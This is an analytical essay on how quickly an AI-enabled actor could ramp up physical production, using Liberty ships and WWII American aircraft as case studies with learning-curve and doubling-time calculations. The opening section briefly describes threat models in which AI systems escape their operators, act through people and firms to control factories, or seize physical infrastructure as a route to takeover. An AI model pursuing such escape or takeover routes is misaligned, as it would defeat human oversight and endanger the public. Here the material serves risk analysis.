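# How fast could an AI-enabled actor scale up physical production?

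## The question and how a production ramp is measured

A production ramp is the period in which output of a product rises from little or nothing to large volume. American aircraft plants went through one in the Second World War, and makers of new cars and phones go through smaller ones. People who study artificial intelligence have lately become interested in ramps because AI can spread much faster than machinery. A developer that has trained an AI system can run copies on all its computers, but robots and drones have to be made in factories, which often don't exist yet.

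Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use this contrast to explain why they worry about software first. A developer can put an improved AI system to work on AI research almost immediately, whereas better hardware typically depends on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a Forethought research note on how fast physical output might grow once AI can do human work, makes the same comparison for robots: millions of copies of a powerful AI system could run as soon as training ended, but building a million units of even a perfect humanoid robot would take years. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, tries to measure this gap.

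The gap matters because a rival may catch up in AI before the leader has built its machines. A developer's lead is the time by which its AI is ahead of its nearest rival's. A lead helps immediately with work done on computers, and Chan and colleagues give cyberspace as a domain where a state might turn a modest lead into a decisive one. But a lead helps with physical work only once the machines for it are built. Suppose the leader needs two years to build them and the rival catches up in AI after one. When the machines are ready, both sides have AI good enough to run them, and the leader keeps only a head start in building. It may lose even that, since a rival who sees what is coming can build factories before it has the AI to fill them with capable robots. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a Forethought podcast conversation, discusses whether an authoritarian state could lose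 the race to human-level AI and still win industrial dominance.

Binder (2026), however, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that military power still rests on industrial capacity, and that an automated economy could double its output about every year. At that rate, a two-year head start would mean four times the production. Forethought thinks a fast "industrial explosion", in which automated factories build more automated factories, could give the leading nation a decisive advantage. Whether a lead in AI lasts long enough to become a lead in hardware therefore depends on how long the first machines take to build and how fast their numbers then grow.

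The term "AI-enabled actor" here covers any state, company, group or AI system whose advantage comes from having more capable AI than its rivals. These actors differ in how they could expand production. A government at war can order car plants to make tanks, while a company has to outbid other buyers for machine tools and builders. Chan and colleagues suggest that a small group inside a company or ministry might have secret access to the best AI, but it would struggle to hide a large building site. Chan and colleagues also consider AI systems that escape their operators and form persistent networks of their own. Such a system would presumably have to work through people, money and existing firms until it controlled factories itself. Forethought notes that many routes to an AI takeover involve gaining control of new physical infrastructure.

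The relevant hardware includes the humanoids, four-legged robots, robotic arms, wheeled robots and drones that Denain and Rivière study, as well as military vehicles and aircraft, ammunition, computer chips, data centres and power stations. Production ramps up differently across these products. Ukrainian drone makers began in workshops, without conventional factories, while a chip plant needs clean rooms and nanometre tolerances.

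### The stages of a ramp

A ramp begins with design, in which engineers settle what the product is and prove that it works. Then someone builds or converts the plant. Tooling follows, which means making, installing and testing the machines, jigs and moulds that this product needs, and teaching workers to use them. The new line then produces its first unit, followed by volume production, in which monthly output climbs towards the plant's capacity. Suppliers have to go through the same stages for each upstream component, a part or material that the final assembler buys, and their ramps run alongside the assembler's ramp or delay it.

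The B-17, an American heavy bomber, shows how long each stage can be. Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences* reconstructs its production at Boeing's Plant No. 2 in Seattle, largely from a US Army Air Forces study made just after the war. Boeing produced the first version in 1935. The only prototype crashed in its first official test flight and a Douglas aircraft won the contract, but the army ordered thirteen test units anyway. Boeing spent the next several years building small batches and changing the design, and had built 134 aircraft by the time it froze the basic design. In July 1940 the War Department issued a letter of intent for 512 of the production version, and Boeing began to plan its expansion of plant, tooling and workforce. It delivered the first five in September 1941, fourteen months later. Output reached 100 a month in July 1942 and 200 in May 1943, and peaked at 362 in March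 1944.

B-17 production peaked 44 months after the order, and the first delivery came in less than a third of that time. But Boeing already had a finished design and a working plant in July 1940. An actor that started with neither would have needed additional years, so describing the B-17 as a fourteen-month case requires that caveat.

### Latency, annual multiplier and doubling time

Latency is the time from the decision to build until new capacity delivers its first unit. In the B-17 example it was fourteen months. Denain and Rivière put the latency of a new robot factory in China at six to nine months if funding is unlimited, though ten to twelve is more usual there. In most Western countries they put it at two years or more. These figures depend on when the count starts. The time for their best reference point, a Tesla car plant in Shanghai, is measured from groundbreaking, which leaves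 out choosing the site, raising the money and agreeing terms with the local government.

Once units are coming out, two measures describe how fast output grows. The annual multiplier is one year's output divided by the output of the year before. The doubling time is the time in which output doubles. If output grows steadily by a multiplier m each year, then after t months it stands at m^(t/12) times its starting level. Setting that equal to 2 and solving for t gives the conversion:

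doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln m

Denain and Rivière estimate that American fighter production grew 2.8-fold a year in the Second World War, so it doubled about every 8 months. Before the war it grew 1.25-fold a year, doubling every 37 months.

| Annual multiplier | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 1.25 | 37 months |
| 1.5 | 21 months |
| 2 | 12 months |
| 2.8 | 8 months |
| 4 | 6 months |
| 10 | 3.6 months |

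The total time to reach a given volume is roughly the latency plus the number of doublings times the doubling time. Suppose the first plant makes 1,000 units a year, the target is 32,000 a year, the latency is 12 months and the doubling time is 8 months. The target is five doublings away, so the ramp takes 12 + (5 × 8) = 52 months. Halving the latency would save 6 months, while halving the doubling time would save 20. If the actor needs only 4,000 units a year, growth takes 16 months, and latency accounts for almost half of the 28-month total.

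If two actors start from the same base and double their output at the same rate, the one that starts earlier leads by a factor of 2^(head start / doubling time). Binder's fourfold advantage corresponds to a 24-month head start with output doubling every 12 months. With a six-month head start, the factor falls to 1.4, or to 1.1 if output also doubles only every three years. A rival that starts with twice as many factories cancels a head start of one doubling time.

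Both measures can mislead. An annual multiplier is undefined when the previous year had no output, and a tiny base inflates it. Denain and Rivière find that humanoid robot output is doubling every six months, but from a base of a few hundred units, and they treat the trend as probably anomalous. Calendar years also distort the multiplier. A plant that opens on 1 October and makes a steady 1,000 units a month produces 3,000 in its first calendar year and 12,000 in its second, a multiplier of 4, though its monthly output never rose. Some writers also use "doubling" to refer to the stock of machines in use, as Forethought does with robots. If production stays flat at 100,000 a year, a fleet of 100,000 doubles in one year and then takes two years to double again.

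### The learning curve

Output can rise because a manufacturer hires more workers and buys more machines, or because each unit comes to need less work. The learning curve describes the fall in labour hours or cost per unit as the number of units already built grows. In its usual form the hours needed for the Nth unit are

h(N) = h(1) × N^(−b)

where h(1) is the hours for the first unit and b sets how steep the fall is. Put 2N in place of N and the hours shrink by a factor of 2^(−b), whatever N was. Each doubling of units built therefore cuts hours by the same fraction, 1 − 2^(−b). GAO's *Unit Formulation*, part of the cost-estimating guidance of the US Congress's audit office, works an example in money with b = 0.322, for which 2^(−b) is 0.8. The first unit costs $1,000, the second $800, the third $702 and the fourth $640.

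In the same example, ten doublings bring the cost of unit 1,024 down to about $107. The next ten, to a little over a million units, take off only another $96 or so. The two falls are proportionally equal, but the second requires about a thousand times as many units. A new product's cost can therefore fall quickly, while a maker that has already built a million units must build another million to cut its cost by a further 20%.

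The idea goes back to a 1936 paper on the factors that affect the cost of airplanes by T. P. Wright, director of engineering at Curtiss-Wright. He plotted cost against the sequence number of the aircraft and found a straight line on logarithmic scales. GAO's *Cumulative Average Formulation* associates Wright with a slightly different version of the curve, in which the average cost of all units so far falls by a constant percentage each time output doubles. If the first ten units average $100 and the first twenty average $90, the second ten must have averaged $80. A quoted learning rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version it refers to.

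Mishina reports that the five B-17s delivered in September 1941 took 142,837 direct labour hours each, about 71 worker-years, and that by August 1944 the figure had fallen to 15,316. A simple fit of the curve gives b = 0.472, or 27.9% fewer hours for each doubling of the total number built. The fall in hours explains only part of the ramp. Monthly deliveries rose 72-fold to their peak, but hours per aircraft never fell by more than a factor of 9.3, so the labour that went into a month's deliveries must have risen almost eightfold as well.

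Researchers dispute whether the fall in hours should be called "learning", and the answer affects how much better planning could speed it up. Mishina points out that total output and the rate of output usually rise together, which makes it hard to separate practice from economies of scale by statistics alone, and he regards the simple B-17 estimate as biased. Wright himself attributed the fall to more practised workers, fewer design changes, set-up time spread over more units, and tooling that let less skilled people do the job. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, notes that Wright avoided calling his result a learning curve, and argues that economists have too little direct evidence to interpret it as one. If hours fall mainly through practice, an actor has to build the early, expensive units before it can build cheap ones, but if they fall mainly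 through tooling and scale, enough money and a good plan could achieve much of the saving in advance. Speeding up can also raise unit costs when a manufacturer exceeds its nominal capacity, and GAO's *Production Rate Effects and Breaks in Production* lists overtime, new equipment, hiring and training among the causes.

### The critical path

Some steps in a ramp can run in parallel. The critical path is the chain of steps that must follow one another and takes the longest. GAO's *Ten Best Practices* for schedules explains that this chain determines the earliest date a project can end. Any step off the chain has some float, which is how long it can slip before it delays the end date.

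A company building a new assembly line might need 6 months to put up the building and 9 months to get the machines, which it can order on the day construction starts. Installing and testing the machines takes another 3 months and can't start until the building is finished and the machines have arrived. The critical path is delivery followed by installation, which takes 12 months, and the building has 3 months of float. Doubling the number of builders to finish the building in half the time would not make the line open any sooner. Getting the machines in 6 months instead of 9 would save 3 months, but even faster delivery would save no more time because the building would not be ready.

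This is why greatly speeding up one task may speed up the whole ramp only slightly. An AI that did all the design and paperwork in an afternoon would shorten a ramp only by the time those tasks take up on the critical path.

### What past ramps can tell

Past ramps show what speeds were possible with the tools and money of their time, and what slowed production down. Denain and Rivière compare growth before and after a demand shock, a sudden, large rise in orders such as a war brings, and find that in the most comparable cases the annual multiplier rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. They also note that American synthetic rubber took four years to grow from almost nothing into an industry, despite wartime urgency and huge government funding. They are unsure whether such cases are too optimistic or too pessimistic a guide for robots. Demand for a machine that could replace most manual labour might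 exceed any wartime demand, but few peacetime governments can redirect whole industries by command.

The records are also biased towards success, with fewer monographs on ramps that stalled. The B-17 was one of the few bombers already judged fit for combat when war broke out, and the study Mishina uses drew on interviews with Boeing staff, incorporated the company's corrections and generally approved of its choices.

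No past case shows what a planner far more capable than any human team would do with the same factories. Denain and Rivière assume ordinary engineers, managers and workers throughout. Some of the delay in a ramp is time spent thinking, such as drawing up the design, finding a supplier or noticing that two steps could overlap, and some is time spent waiting for steel or for a machine that another firm has not finished making. Chan and colleagues take the prospect of superhuman AI seriously, but they list the time needed to create supply chains for specialised materials among the reasons why such systems might not speed up technology much. Historical schedules seldom separate the two kinds of delay, so estimating what AI could remove requires working out which kind each step involved.

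## Liberty ships, 1941 to 1945

The Liberty ship was a plain steam-powered cargo vessel about 440 feet long. American yards built some 2,700 of them between 1941 and 1945, the longest production run of any single ship design. The programme is a useful test of how fast a country can scale up production because most of the yards did not exist when it began. There are also unusually detailed records of the labour that went into each ship, though economists have disagreed for decades about how to interpret them.

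### The British order and a borrowed design

In the last four months of 1939, German submarines, mines, aircraft and warships sank more than 215 merchant ships, and by early 1940 Britain was losing ships faster than its yards could replace them. In September 1940 Britain sent a mission to the United States to order 60 cargo ships, each able to carry about 10,000 tons. The mission soon found that American yards had too few berths, the sloping platforms where shipbuilders assemble hulls before launching them, so filling the order would first require new yards (Bourneuf 1990, *Workhorse of the Fleet*).

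On 20 December 1940 the British signed contracts for two yards, one in Maine and one in Richmond, California, and for 30 ships from each. The Richmond yard laid the keel of its first ship, the *Ocean Vanguard*, on 14 April 1941 and delivered it on 27 October. The time from contract to first delivery was about ten months, including the construction of the yard.

The yards could start so soon because the design already existed. British shipbuilders had refined a slow, economical cargo steamer during the slump of the 1930s, and the mission brought the plans. American factories couldn't use them unchanged, because British yards made only about 30% as many drawings as American ones, since their workers settled many details on the job. Gibbs & Cox, a firm of naval architects with about a thousand staff, redrew the ship to suit American practice and to replace most of the riveting with welding.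 The 80 British plans for the main engine grew to about 550, because a new manufacturer in Ohio needed drawings of details that experienced British fitters already knew. The manufacturer signed its contract in January 1941 and delivered the first engine in July.

President Roosevelt announced an American programme of 200 ships on 3 January 1941. The US Maritime Commission, the agency responsible for merchant shipping, sketched an alternative to the British design, with a straighter hull that would be easier to build. At a meeting on 8 January, the head of Gibbs & Cox warned that a new design would cause delay, while others argued that faster construction would later make up for it. Admiral Vickery, the commission's vice-chairman, chose the British ship. Nobody had tested the new hull at sea, and Gibbs & Cox were already drawing the British one.

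The commission then simplified the borrowed design. It replaced the bulky British boilers with a type that railways could carry in pieces, and it cut the number of plate thicknesses from 75 to 27. It also departed from its own standards on about 35 points, leaving out fire detection and mechanical ventilation and shrinking the crew's cabins. Congress was told that this was a "five-year" vessel. The first yard laid a keel on 30 April 1941 and delivered the ship on 30 December, just under a year after Roosevelt's announcement.

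### New yards, welding and prefabrication

Admiral Land, the commission's chairman, expected trouble finding managers, skilled workers, steel and, above all, machine tools. In December 1940 he told Roosevelt that the shortage of machine tools was the worst material bottleneck in the defence programme, and he advised building no more than four yards for the British order. He also thought new yards could mainly assemble parts cut and shaped elsewhere by bridge builders and steel fabricators, and so need fewer machine tools. In the end the yards did most of the fabrication themselves.

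Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, describes a typical yard. Steel plates entered on the inland side and passed through a large area where workers welded them into sections of the ship. Cranes or rail wagons took the sections to a berth, and other cranes lifted them onto the hull. After the launch, tugs moved the ship to a nearby dock for painting, wiring and rigging, and the yard usually laid another keel on the empty berth within a day. Yards could train newcomers in welding more quickly than in riveting. Working away from the berth also let welders hold a plate at a convenient angle or use an automatic machine. According to the naval history blog Naval Gazing, the sections often weighed up to 45 tons, and workers assembled about 80% of a ship's steel before laying the keel.

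The reason for doing so much elsewhere was that berths limited output. A yard's launches per month are roughly

number of berths × 30 / days each ship spends on the berth

so halving the time on the berth doubles output without another berth. Oregon Shipbuilding had 11 berths and for a while in mid-1943 kept each ship on them for only 17 days. That implies about 19 launches a month, and the yard averaged 16 Liberty deliveries a month over the year.

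Prefabrication also makes the usual figure for building time misleadingly low, because that figure counts only the days from keel laying to delivery. In 1943 an average ship took about 50 days by this measure, but another 35 days of fabrication came before that. Some of the reported fall in building time therefore came from moving work to before the keel was laid.

Bourneuf counts 2,710 ships, of which 2,580 were standard cargo ships. The rest were tankers, coal carriers and transports for tanks and aircraft. Sixteen yards built them, or 18 if the two sister yards in Richmond and the two in South Portland, Maine, are counted separately.

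| Year | Ships delivered | Annual multiplier | Average days from keel to delivery, at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 2 | – | 236 |
| 1942 | 542 | 271 | 55 |
| 1943 | 1,295 | 2.4 | 42 |
| 1944 | 727 | 0.6 | 49 |
| 1945 | 144 | 0.2 | 106 |

(The building times leave out tankers and coal carriers, and the last one is for October 1945.)

The multiplier of 271 mostly reflects the tiny base of 1941, so monthly figures for the standard ships are more informative. Deliveries rose from 3 in January 1942 to 51 in June, doubling about every five weeks, while the number of yards delivering ships grew from two to nine. These yards had been under construction since 1941 and finished their first ships at about the same time. From June 1942 to the peak of 120 in May 1943, deliveries doubled only about every nine months, even though six more yards had started delivering. The peak came 28 months after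 Roosevelt's announcement. Output then declined gradually as yards finished their contracts or switched to other types, such as the faster Victory ship, so the fall in 1944 was not due to a lack of capacity.

Bourneuf estimates that the programme's ships and shipyards needed more than 1.5 million additional workers, and that the industries supplying them needed at least another million.

### Calship and the other large yards

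The best-documented yard was that of the California Shipbuilding Corporation (Calship), on Terminal Island in Los Angeles. Thompson reconstructed its history, including the labour hours for each ship, from Maritime Commission and Coast Guard records in the US National Archives.

Construction of the yard began on 10 January 1941. Calship laid its first keel on 24 May, with much of the yard still unfinished, and delivered the ship on 27 February 1942. Its latency was therefore about thirteen and a half months, made up of four and a half months before the first keel was laid and nine months building the ship.

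That first ship took 1.73 million hours of labour and cost $3.8 million. The last of Calship's 336 Liberty ships, delivered in May 1944, took 474,857 hours and cost $2.7 million. Going from 1 ship to 336 takes about 8.4 doublings, and over that span hours per ship fell to 27.4% of their starting level. The learning-curve formula gives a ratio of 0.274^(1/8.4), or 0.857, per doubling, so hours per ship fell by about 14% each time the number of ships built doubled.

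The same calculation for the other three of the four largest yards gives lower rates:

| Yard | Liberty ships | Hours, first ship | Hours, last ship | Hours, best ship | Fall per doubling | Days from keel to delivery: first / last / best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calship | 336 | 1,735,000 | 475,000 | 406,000 | 14% | 273 / 48 / 31 |
| Richmond No. 2 | 351 | 1,164,000 | 352,000 | 302,000 | 13% | 159 / 27 / 7 |
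| Bethlehem-Fairfield, Baltimore | 384 | 1,199,000 | 465,000 | 412,000 | 10% | 244 / 40 / 28 |
| Oregon | 330 | 1,058,000 | 530,000 | 294,000 | 8% | 253 / 25 / 20 |

(Thompson gives 284 ships for Bethlehem-Fairfield, probably a misprint, since Bourneuf's yearly counts for the yard add up to 384.)

A learning rate calculated from a yard's first and last ships depends heavily on those two ships. Oregon looks like the slowest learner, yet it built the ship that took the fewest hours. Its last ship took almost twice as many hours as its best, perhaps because the yard was winding down its Liberty work by then. Calship looks like the fastest learner partly because its first ship took so many hours. All four yards still cut their hours per ship by at least half between their first and last ships, and by about two-thirds or more between their first and best.

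### The ship built in a week

Richmond No. 2 set its best time of seven days with the *Robert E. Peary*. The yard laid the keel at midnight on 7 November 1942 and launched the ship 4 days, 15 hours and 26 minutes later. Three days after the launch, the ship was at sea on trials.

Most of the work came before workers laid the keel. By then, welders had finished 152,000 feet of welding, leaving 57,800 feet to do on the berth. Workers had also combined about 250,000 separate items into large sections, so the cranes made only 97 lifts, an average of one every 69 minutes. One section was the main deckhouse, complete with its clocks and signal flags.

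Thompson calls the ship a publicity stunt carried out under exceptional circumstances. The yard's next fastest ship took 25 days, and the fastest from any of the other three yards took 20 days, at Oregon. The average across all yards that November was 56 days.

Richmond No. 2 could not have sustained the *Peary*'s pace on every berth. If each of its 12 berths had launched a ship every 4.6 days, the yard would have launched more than 900 in a year, but it delivered 187 in 1943. The prefabrication shops would have had to feed the berths at about five times their actual rate, and the steel mills and engine makers would have had to increase their output to match. The *Peary* set its record for time on a berth because the yard concentrated its other resources on one ship.

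### Did the shipbuilders learn?

A 1945 article by Allen Searle in the *Monthly Labor Review* first drew economists' attention to the fall in hours. Searle analyzed each yard separately and found that each doubling of the number of ships built cut the hours per ship by 12 to 24%. Calship's 14% is near the lower end of that range.

In 1965 Leonard Rapping tried to separate the effect of experience from the effect of more berths and more workers. He used a production function, an equation that relates a yard's output to what goes into it:

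y = A × e^(λt) × W^α × L^β × Y^γ

Here y is the yard's deliveries in a month, W is its number of berths, L is the hours its employees worked, and Y is everything it has built so far. The term e^(λt) accounts for steady improvement in methods at all yards over time, and A is a constant. The exponent γ measures the effect of experience. Rapping estimated the equation on data from 15 yards and got an average γ of 0.23 over six versions. With the same berths and hours, a yard that had built twice as many ships would therefore deliver 2^0.23, or 1.17, times as much. Time by itself had no significant effect.

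Rapping warned readers to treat the results with "extreme caution", but others were less careful. The influential economist Robert Lucas wrote in *Making a Miracle* (1993) that the Liberty data were the best evidence he knew of on how productivity changes on the job, and he particularly admired the "cleanness of the experiment". The experiment is clean if the yards kept the same equipment and methods and built the same ship throughout, because practice is then almost the only thing left to explain the gain.

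Thompson went to the archives to check those three conditions and found that none of them held.

**Equipment.** Rapping had no data on machinery, so he used the number of berths as a measure of a yard's capital. That number hardly changed over a yard's life, but the cranes and shops around the berths did. In January and April 1941 the Maritime Commission approved $9.1 million for Calship's original berths and plant, a third of what it eventually spent there. In January 1942, when the yard had laid about twenty keels, the commission approved $2.8 million for a larger prefabrication plant and automatic welding. That June, with fifty keels laid, it added $1.9 million for heavier cranes and more welding equipment. Economists call this increase in machinery and plant per worker capital deepening.

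The new equipment arrived as the count of finished ships rose, so their effects are easy to confuse in a statistical test. At Calship the correlation between the two (in logarithms) is 0.91. When Thompson ran Rapping's equation on Calship alone, the exponent on past output was 0.30. When he replaced past output with total capital spending, the exponent on spending was 0.34. A comparison across yards also suggests that equipment mattered, though less clearly. Four yards with above-average productivity had 41 tons of crane capacity per berth, against 27 tons at three yards below average. But Bethlehem-Fairfield, one of the less productive three, had spent more on machinery per berth than any of the other yards.

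The dates Thompson cites are good evidence that demand triggered the investment in new plant. Calship won a contract for 109 more ships on 16 January 1942 and one for 60 more on 16 June 1942, and the commission approved the new plant on the same days. Officials justified the spending by the larger orders. But the dates don't show who worked out what to buy. The yards may well have learned which cranes they needed by building the first fifty ships, so that experience reached the workers in the form of equipment. Vickery told Congress that extra spending often came from "everybody thinking of something new they wanted", and he travelled between yards telling each what the others did better.

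Workers built the earliest ships in yards that were still under construction. In South Portland, more than three months after the first keel was laid, only five of the seven planned cranes had arrived and only three worked. Workers were assembling two of the four ships then in progress largely by manual welding. At Calship, labour per ship fluctuated until the twenty-first keel, laid in late January 1942, and then fell steadily. That ship took 119 days, compared with 157 for the one begun two weeks earlier. Thompson concludes that the improvement came from access to a finished prefabrication plant rather than from practice, and he attributes the whole 45% fall in hours over the first twenty ships to the completion of the yard.

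This attribution is an assumption, because no records show how much the missing cranes slowed each ship. The workers on those twenty ships were also new to the job, and their inexperience must surely account for some of the 45%. The shape of the learning curve cannot settle the matter either, because the two periods look much the same on it despite their supposedly different causes. With Thompson's 45%, Calship's hours fell by about 13% per doubling up to the twenty-first ship and about 16% per doubling afterwards.

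**The ship itself.** Thompson's remaining objection is that the later ships were worse, and the evidence for that comes from cracked hulls.

### The fractures

On 16 January 1943 the *Schenectady*, a day-old tanker, broke almost in two while moored in calm water at a dock in Oregon. Ten other ships, most of them Liberties, had already suffered serious fractures. By June 1946, 103 Liberty ships had had at least one fracture that sank or endangered them, and another 291 had had lesser cracks that could have grown into such a fracture. Of the 306 standard cargo ships built at Calship, 63 eventually cracked.

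According to Bourneuf's summary, a navy board of investigation found several causes acting together. The design had square hatch corners, which concentrate stress. A riveted hull could tolerate them, but in a welded hull a crack can spread from plate to plate. The steel turned brittle in the cold, some of the welding was poor, and crews sailed heavily loaded ships through winter storms.

Haste contributed a lot to poor welding. Some yards paid bonuses for fast work, and some welders responded by "slugging", or filling a groove with loose metal and covering it with a thin weld. Unskilled welders at Calship had skilled friends take their qualifying tests for them. The American Bureau of Shipping, which inspected the ships and later published Bourneuf's history, also put speed first. In early 1942 it wrote to the yards that "early completion of serviceable ships is of greater national importance"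 than perfect durability.

Thompson tested whether faster work meant weaker ships by relating each Calship vessel's labour hours to whether it later cracked. He controlled for how long the ship had served and for design changes that all yards had adopted by May 1943. Among ships begun before those changes, the chance of a fracture rose from about zero to almost a third as direct labour fell from 1.25 million hours to 350,000. The relationship held when he also controlled for the date of construction. Among ships begun after the changes, the chance at 350,000 hours was about one in ten. Design therefore explains much of the cracking, but labour hours also mattered.

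The cracks added little to the labour the ships required. Thompson assumes that a serious fracture took a ship out of service for two months and required 150,000 hours of repairs, and that a lesser one took a month and 50,000 hours. On those assumptions, the expected loss never exceeds 3% of the labour hours needed to build the first ship, and it would still be small if the figures were much higher. The calculation leaves out the danger to crews. Most of the ships also lasted much longer than their reputation suggested. Private owners bought nearly 1,200 after the war, and some were still trading in the early 1970s.

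### How much is left for learning

Thompson's 1997 working paper combines these effects. After discarding the first twenty ships, he estimates that a 1% rise in Calship's capital cut hours per ship by about 1.6%, while a 1% rise in employment raised them by about 0.6%. Together, the unfinished yard, added capital, changes in shifts and staffing, and lower quality explain all but about 5% of the fall in hours on average, and all but 10% at worst. He concludes that there is "no room for learning by doing".

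That conclusion is too strong for the method. An effect of 1.6% is enormous, since it implies that doubling the plant would cut the labour in each ship by two-thirds. If a regression includes capital but leaves out experience, its estimate for capital will include the effect of experience, because the two rose together. Thompson also uses past output to correct for errors in his capital figures, which is valid only if past output has no effect of its own on hours. The procedure therefore assumes there was no learning, which is what it is supposed to test. Thompson says himself that his estimates of how fast new plant came into use rest on "creative guesswork".

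The journal version, published four years later, is more cautious. In the abstract of *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Thompson (2001) claims that estimates of the rate of learning are sensitive to the new capital data and that part of the measured gain came at the expense of quality. The abstract omits the earlier claim to have explained virtually all of the gain. The later position is the one to rely on. Searle's and Rapping's figures probably overstate the effect of practice alone, but nobody has shown that practice had no effect.

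If a shipyard loses skill when experienced people leave or work stops, rapid hiring and high turnover would slow a scale-up, and the benefits of past production would fade. Earlier studies of the Liberty yards reported substantial forgetting of this kind. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, re-estimated it from archival records, allowing for changes in the types of ship a yard built, and examined its link with labour turnover. His rates of forgetting are much smaller than the earlier ones and may be zero. This fits the idea that much of a yard's productivity came from its cranes, layout and procedures, which stayed when people left.

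### What set the pace

Vickery told Congress in August 1942 that it took "about a year" to set up a yard and get it really producing. The actual times were close to that, at ten months for the first British ship, twelve for the American programme and thirteen and a half for Calship. Design added little to that time, because the British had already done most of it and the rest overlapped with construction. Calship's builders broke ground almost three weeks before the commission chose a ship. Building the berths, cranes and shops, and then slowly assembling the first hulls, determined how long it took.

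Foresight might have saved more time after the first deliveries than before them. The commission enlarged the programme several times as the war worsened, and Calship received its bigger cranes and prefabrication plant only when the new orders came. A planner who had known in January 1941 that the country would need 2,700 ships could have asked for all of that equipment at the outset, though manufacturers might not have been able to supply it. South Portland had asked for seven cranes and was still waiting for two after it had started work on four ships.

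Some of the speed also came from accepting worse ships. A government losing cargo to submarines every week could reasonably prefer a ship with a one-in-three chance of cracking to one that arrived months later. A manufacturer that answers to customers and safety regulators would find that choice much harder to make, so peacetime producers should not expect to match the yards' pace just by copying their methods.

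## American military aircraft, 1938 to 1944

While the Liberty yards were building one simple ship from a borrowed design, American aircraft makers were expanding production of far more complicated machines, whose designs the armed forces kept changing. In 1937 the industry built only about 3,100 aircraft, most of them small private planes, and its output was worth about a quarter of the country's output of cans. Over the whole war it built about 325,000 aircraft.

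| Year | Aircraft built | Annual multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 5,900 | – |
| 1940 | 12,800 | 2.2 |
| 1941 | 26,300 | 2.1 |
| 1942 | 47,800 | 1.8 |
| 1943 | 85,900 | 1.8 |
| 1944 | 96,300 | 1.1 |

(These counts include civilian aircraft, which made up more than half of the 1939 total.)

By this count, output grew 16-fold in five years, or about 1.75-fold a year. But the count treats a light trainer and a four-engine bomber as equal, so the industry usually measured output by weight. The weight of aircraft built rose 64-fold between 1939 and 1944, or about 2.3-fold a year, doubling every 10 months. This is a little slower than the 2.8-fold a year that Denain and Rivière estimate for fighters alone. Makers of airframes (the aircraft without its engines) employed 59,000 people in 1940 and 939,000 in 1943, when another 339,000 were building engines.

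### Orders from abroad and the 50,000 target

Growth began well before the United States entered the war in December 1941. In 1938 Britain ordered up to 250 Hudson bombers from Lockheed for about $25 million, when the company's yearly revenue was $2–3 million. Lockheed doubled its workforce to build them. In the same year France ordered $2 million of engines from Pratt & Whitney, which was close to bankruptcy, and followed with an $85 million order in 1939. By 1940 the two countries had ordered more than 6,000 aircraft, worth about seven times the American industry's 1936 output. They had also invested $72 million in American aircraft factories. French money allowed Pratt & Whitney to double its floor space and Wright, another engine maker, to triple its own. By one estimate, this investment brought the American expansion forward by a year.

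On 16 May 1940, six days after Germany attacked France and the Low Countries, President Roosevelt called for 50,000 aircraft a year. That was about 25 times the number of military aircraft built in 1939 and more than eight times what existing plans provided for. In *Learning by Necessity*, a study of the wartime aircraft plants, Ilzetzki (2023) recounts that the economists Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets thought the country lacked the capacity to meet the target. The industry built almost twice the 50,000 target in 1944, but it missed the higher targets Roosevelt set after Pearl Harbor, which were 60,000 for 1942 and 125,000 for 1943.

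Orders lagged behind funding. A hundred days after Roosevelt's speech, the government had ordered only 343 aircraft. The law capped profits on military contracts and required a long audit before production could begin. Manufacturers waited while Congress debated changing the law. Congress then suspended the cap and let companies write off the cost of a new factory against tax over five years instead of twenty. Most contracts now repaid a manufacturer's costs and added a fixed fee.

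Even on these terms, the companies could not finance the expansion themselves, and banks were reluctant to lend for plants that might soon stand idle. The government therefore paid for most of the new factories and hired companies to run them. Much of the money came through the Defense Plant Corporation, a federal lender. North American Aviation used this money to build a plant in Dallas and lease machine tools for its Los Angeles plant. By December 1941 North American had six times its earlier factory space and 23,000 employees, up from 3,400 in 1939. By the end of the war, the federal government owned about 90% of the country's capacity to make aircraft.

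Production peaked in 1944, six years after the first big British order, four years after the 50,000-aircraft target and about two years after Pearl Harbor. Counting from Pearl Harbor leaves out the years when foreign customers and the American government paid for the first round of plants.

### From the first drawing to the 500th aircraft

Most of the aircraft that the United States used in World War II took two to three years to go from the start of design to the fifth unit, and nearly all then took more than a year to reach the 500th. At that pace, a design begun on the day of Pearl Harbor would have reached its fifth aircraft between December 1943 and December 1944, and its 500th no earlier than 1945. Design work on nearly every type that the country built in large numbers began before June 1940. Wartime spending could multiply the output of those types but could not have produced a new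 one in time to matter much.

This was partly because aircraft were much harder to make than the goods American factories already made in volume. A car had about 5,000 parts. A B-25, a twin-engine bomber, had about 165,000, excluding its engines and instruments, and 150,000 rivets held it together. Before the war, workers assembled each aircraft in place, largely by hand. Ilzetzki recounts that a Ford executive who visited the Consolidated Aircraft factory in San Diego compared this to the way "a tailor would cut and fit a suit of clothes". An aircraft cost 30 to 40 times as much per pound as a car.

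Aircraft engines also had to be made far more precisely than car engines. A Ford V8 of the 1930s produced about 85 horsepower and weighed almost 7 pounds per horsepower. An aircraft engine produced 1,000 to 2,000 horsepower, weighed 1 to 2 pounds per horsepower, and regularly ran at full power, which car engines almost never did. An aircraft engine and its parts might go through 70,000 inspections during manufacture. At one Ford aircraft engine plant, about 3,000 of the 15,500 workers were inspectors.

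Manufacturers had to make special tools for each type of aircraft. Aircraft skin consists of thin aluminium sheets bent into complex curves, and large frames called jigs held the sheets in shape while workers fastened them together. Engineers drew cross-sections of the aircraft at regular intervals, built a steel skeleton from the drawings, covered it with plaster and shaped the tools from the plaster model. Each step had to wait for the one before it, which put them on the critical path. Companies from outside the industry also needed new tools. When Ford set up a plant to make Pratt & Whitney engines, its existing equipment could supply only about 10% of the tools it needed.

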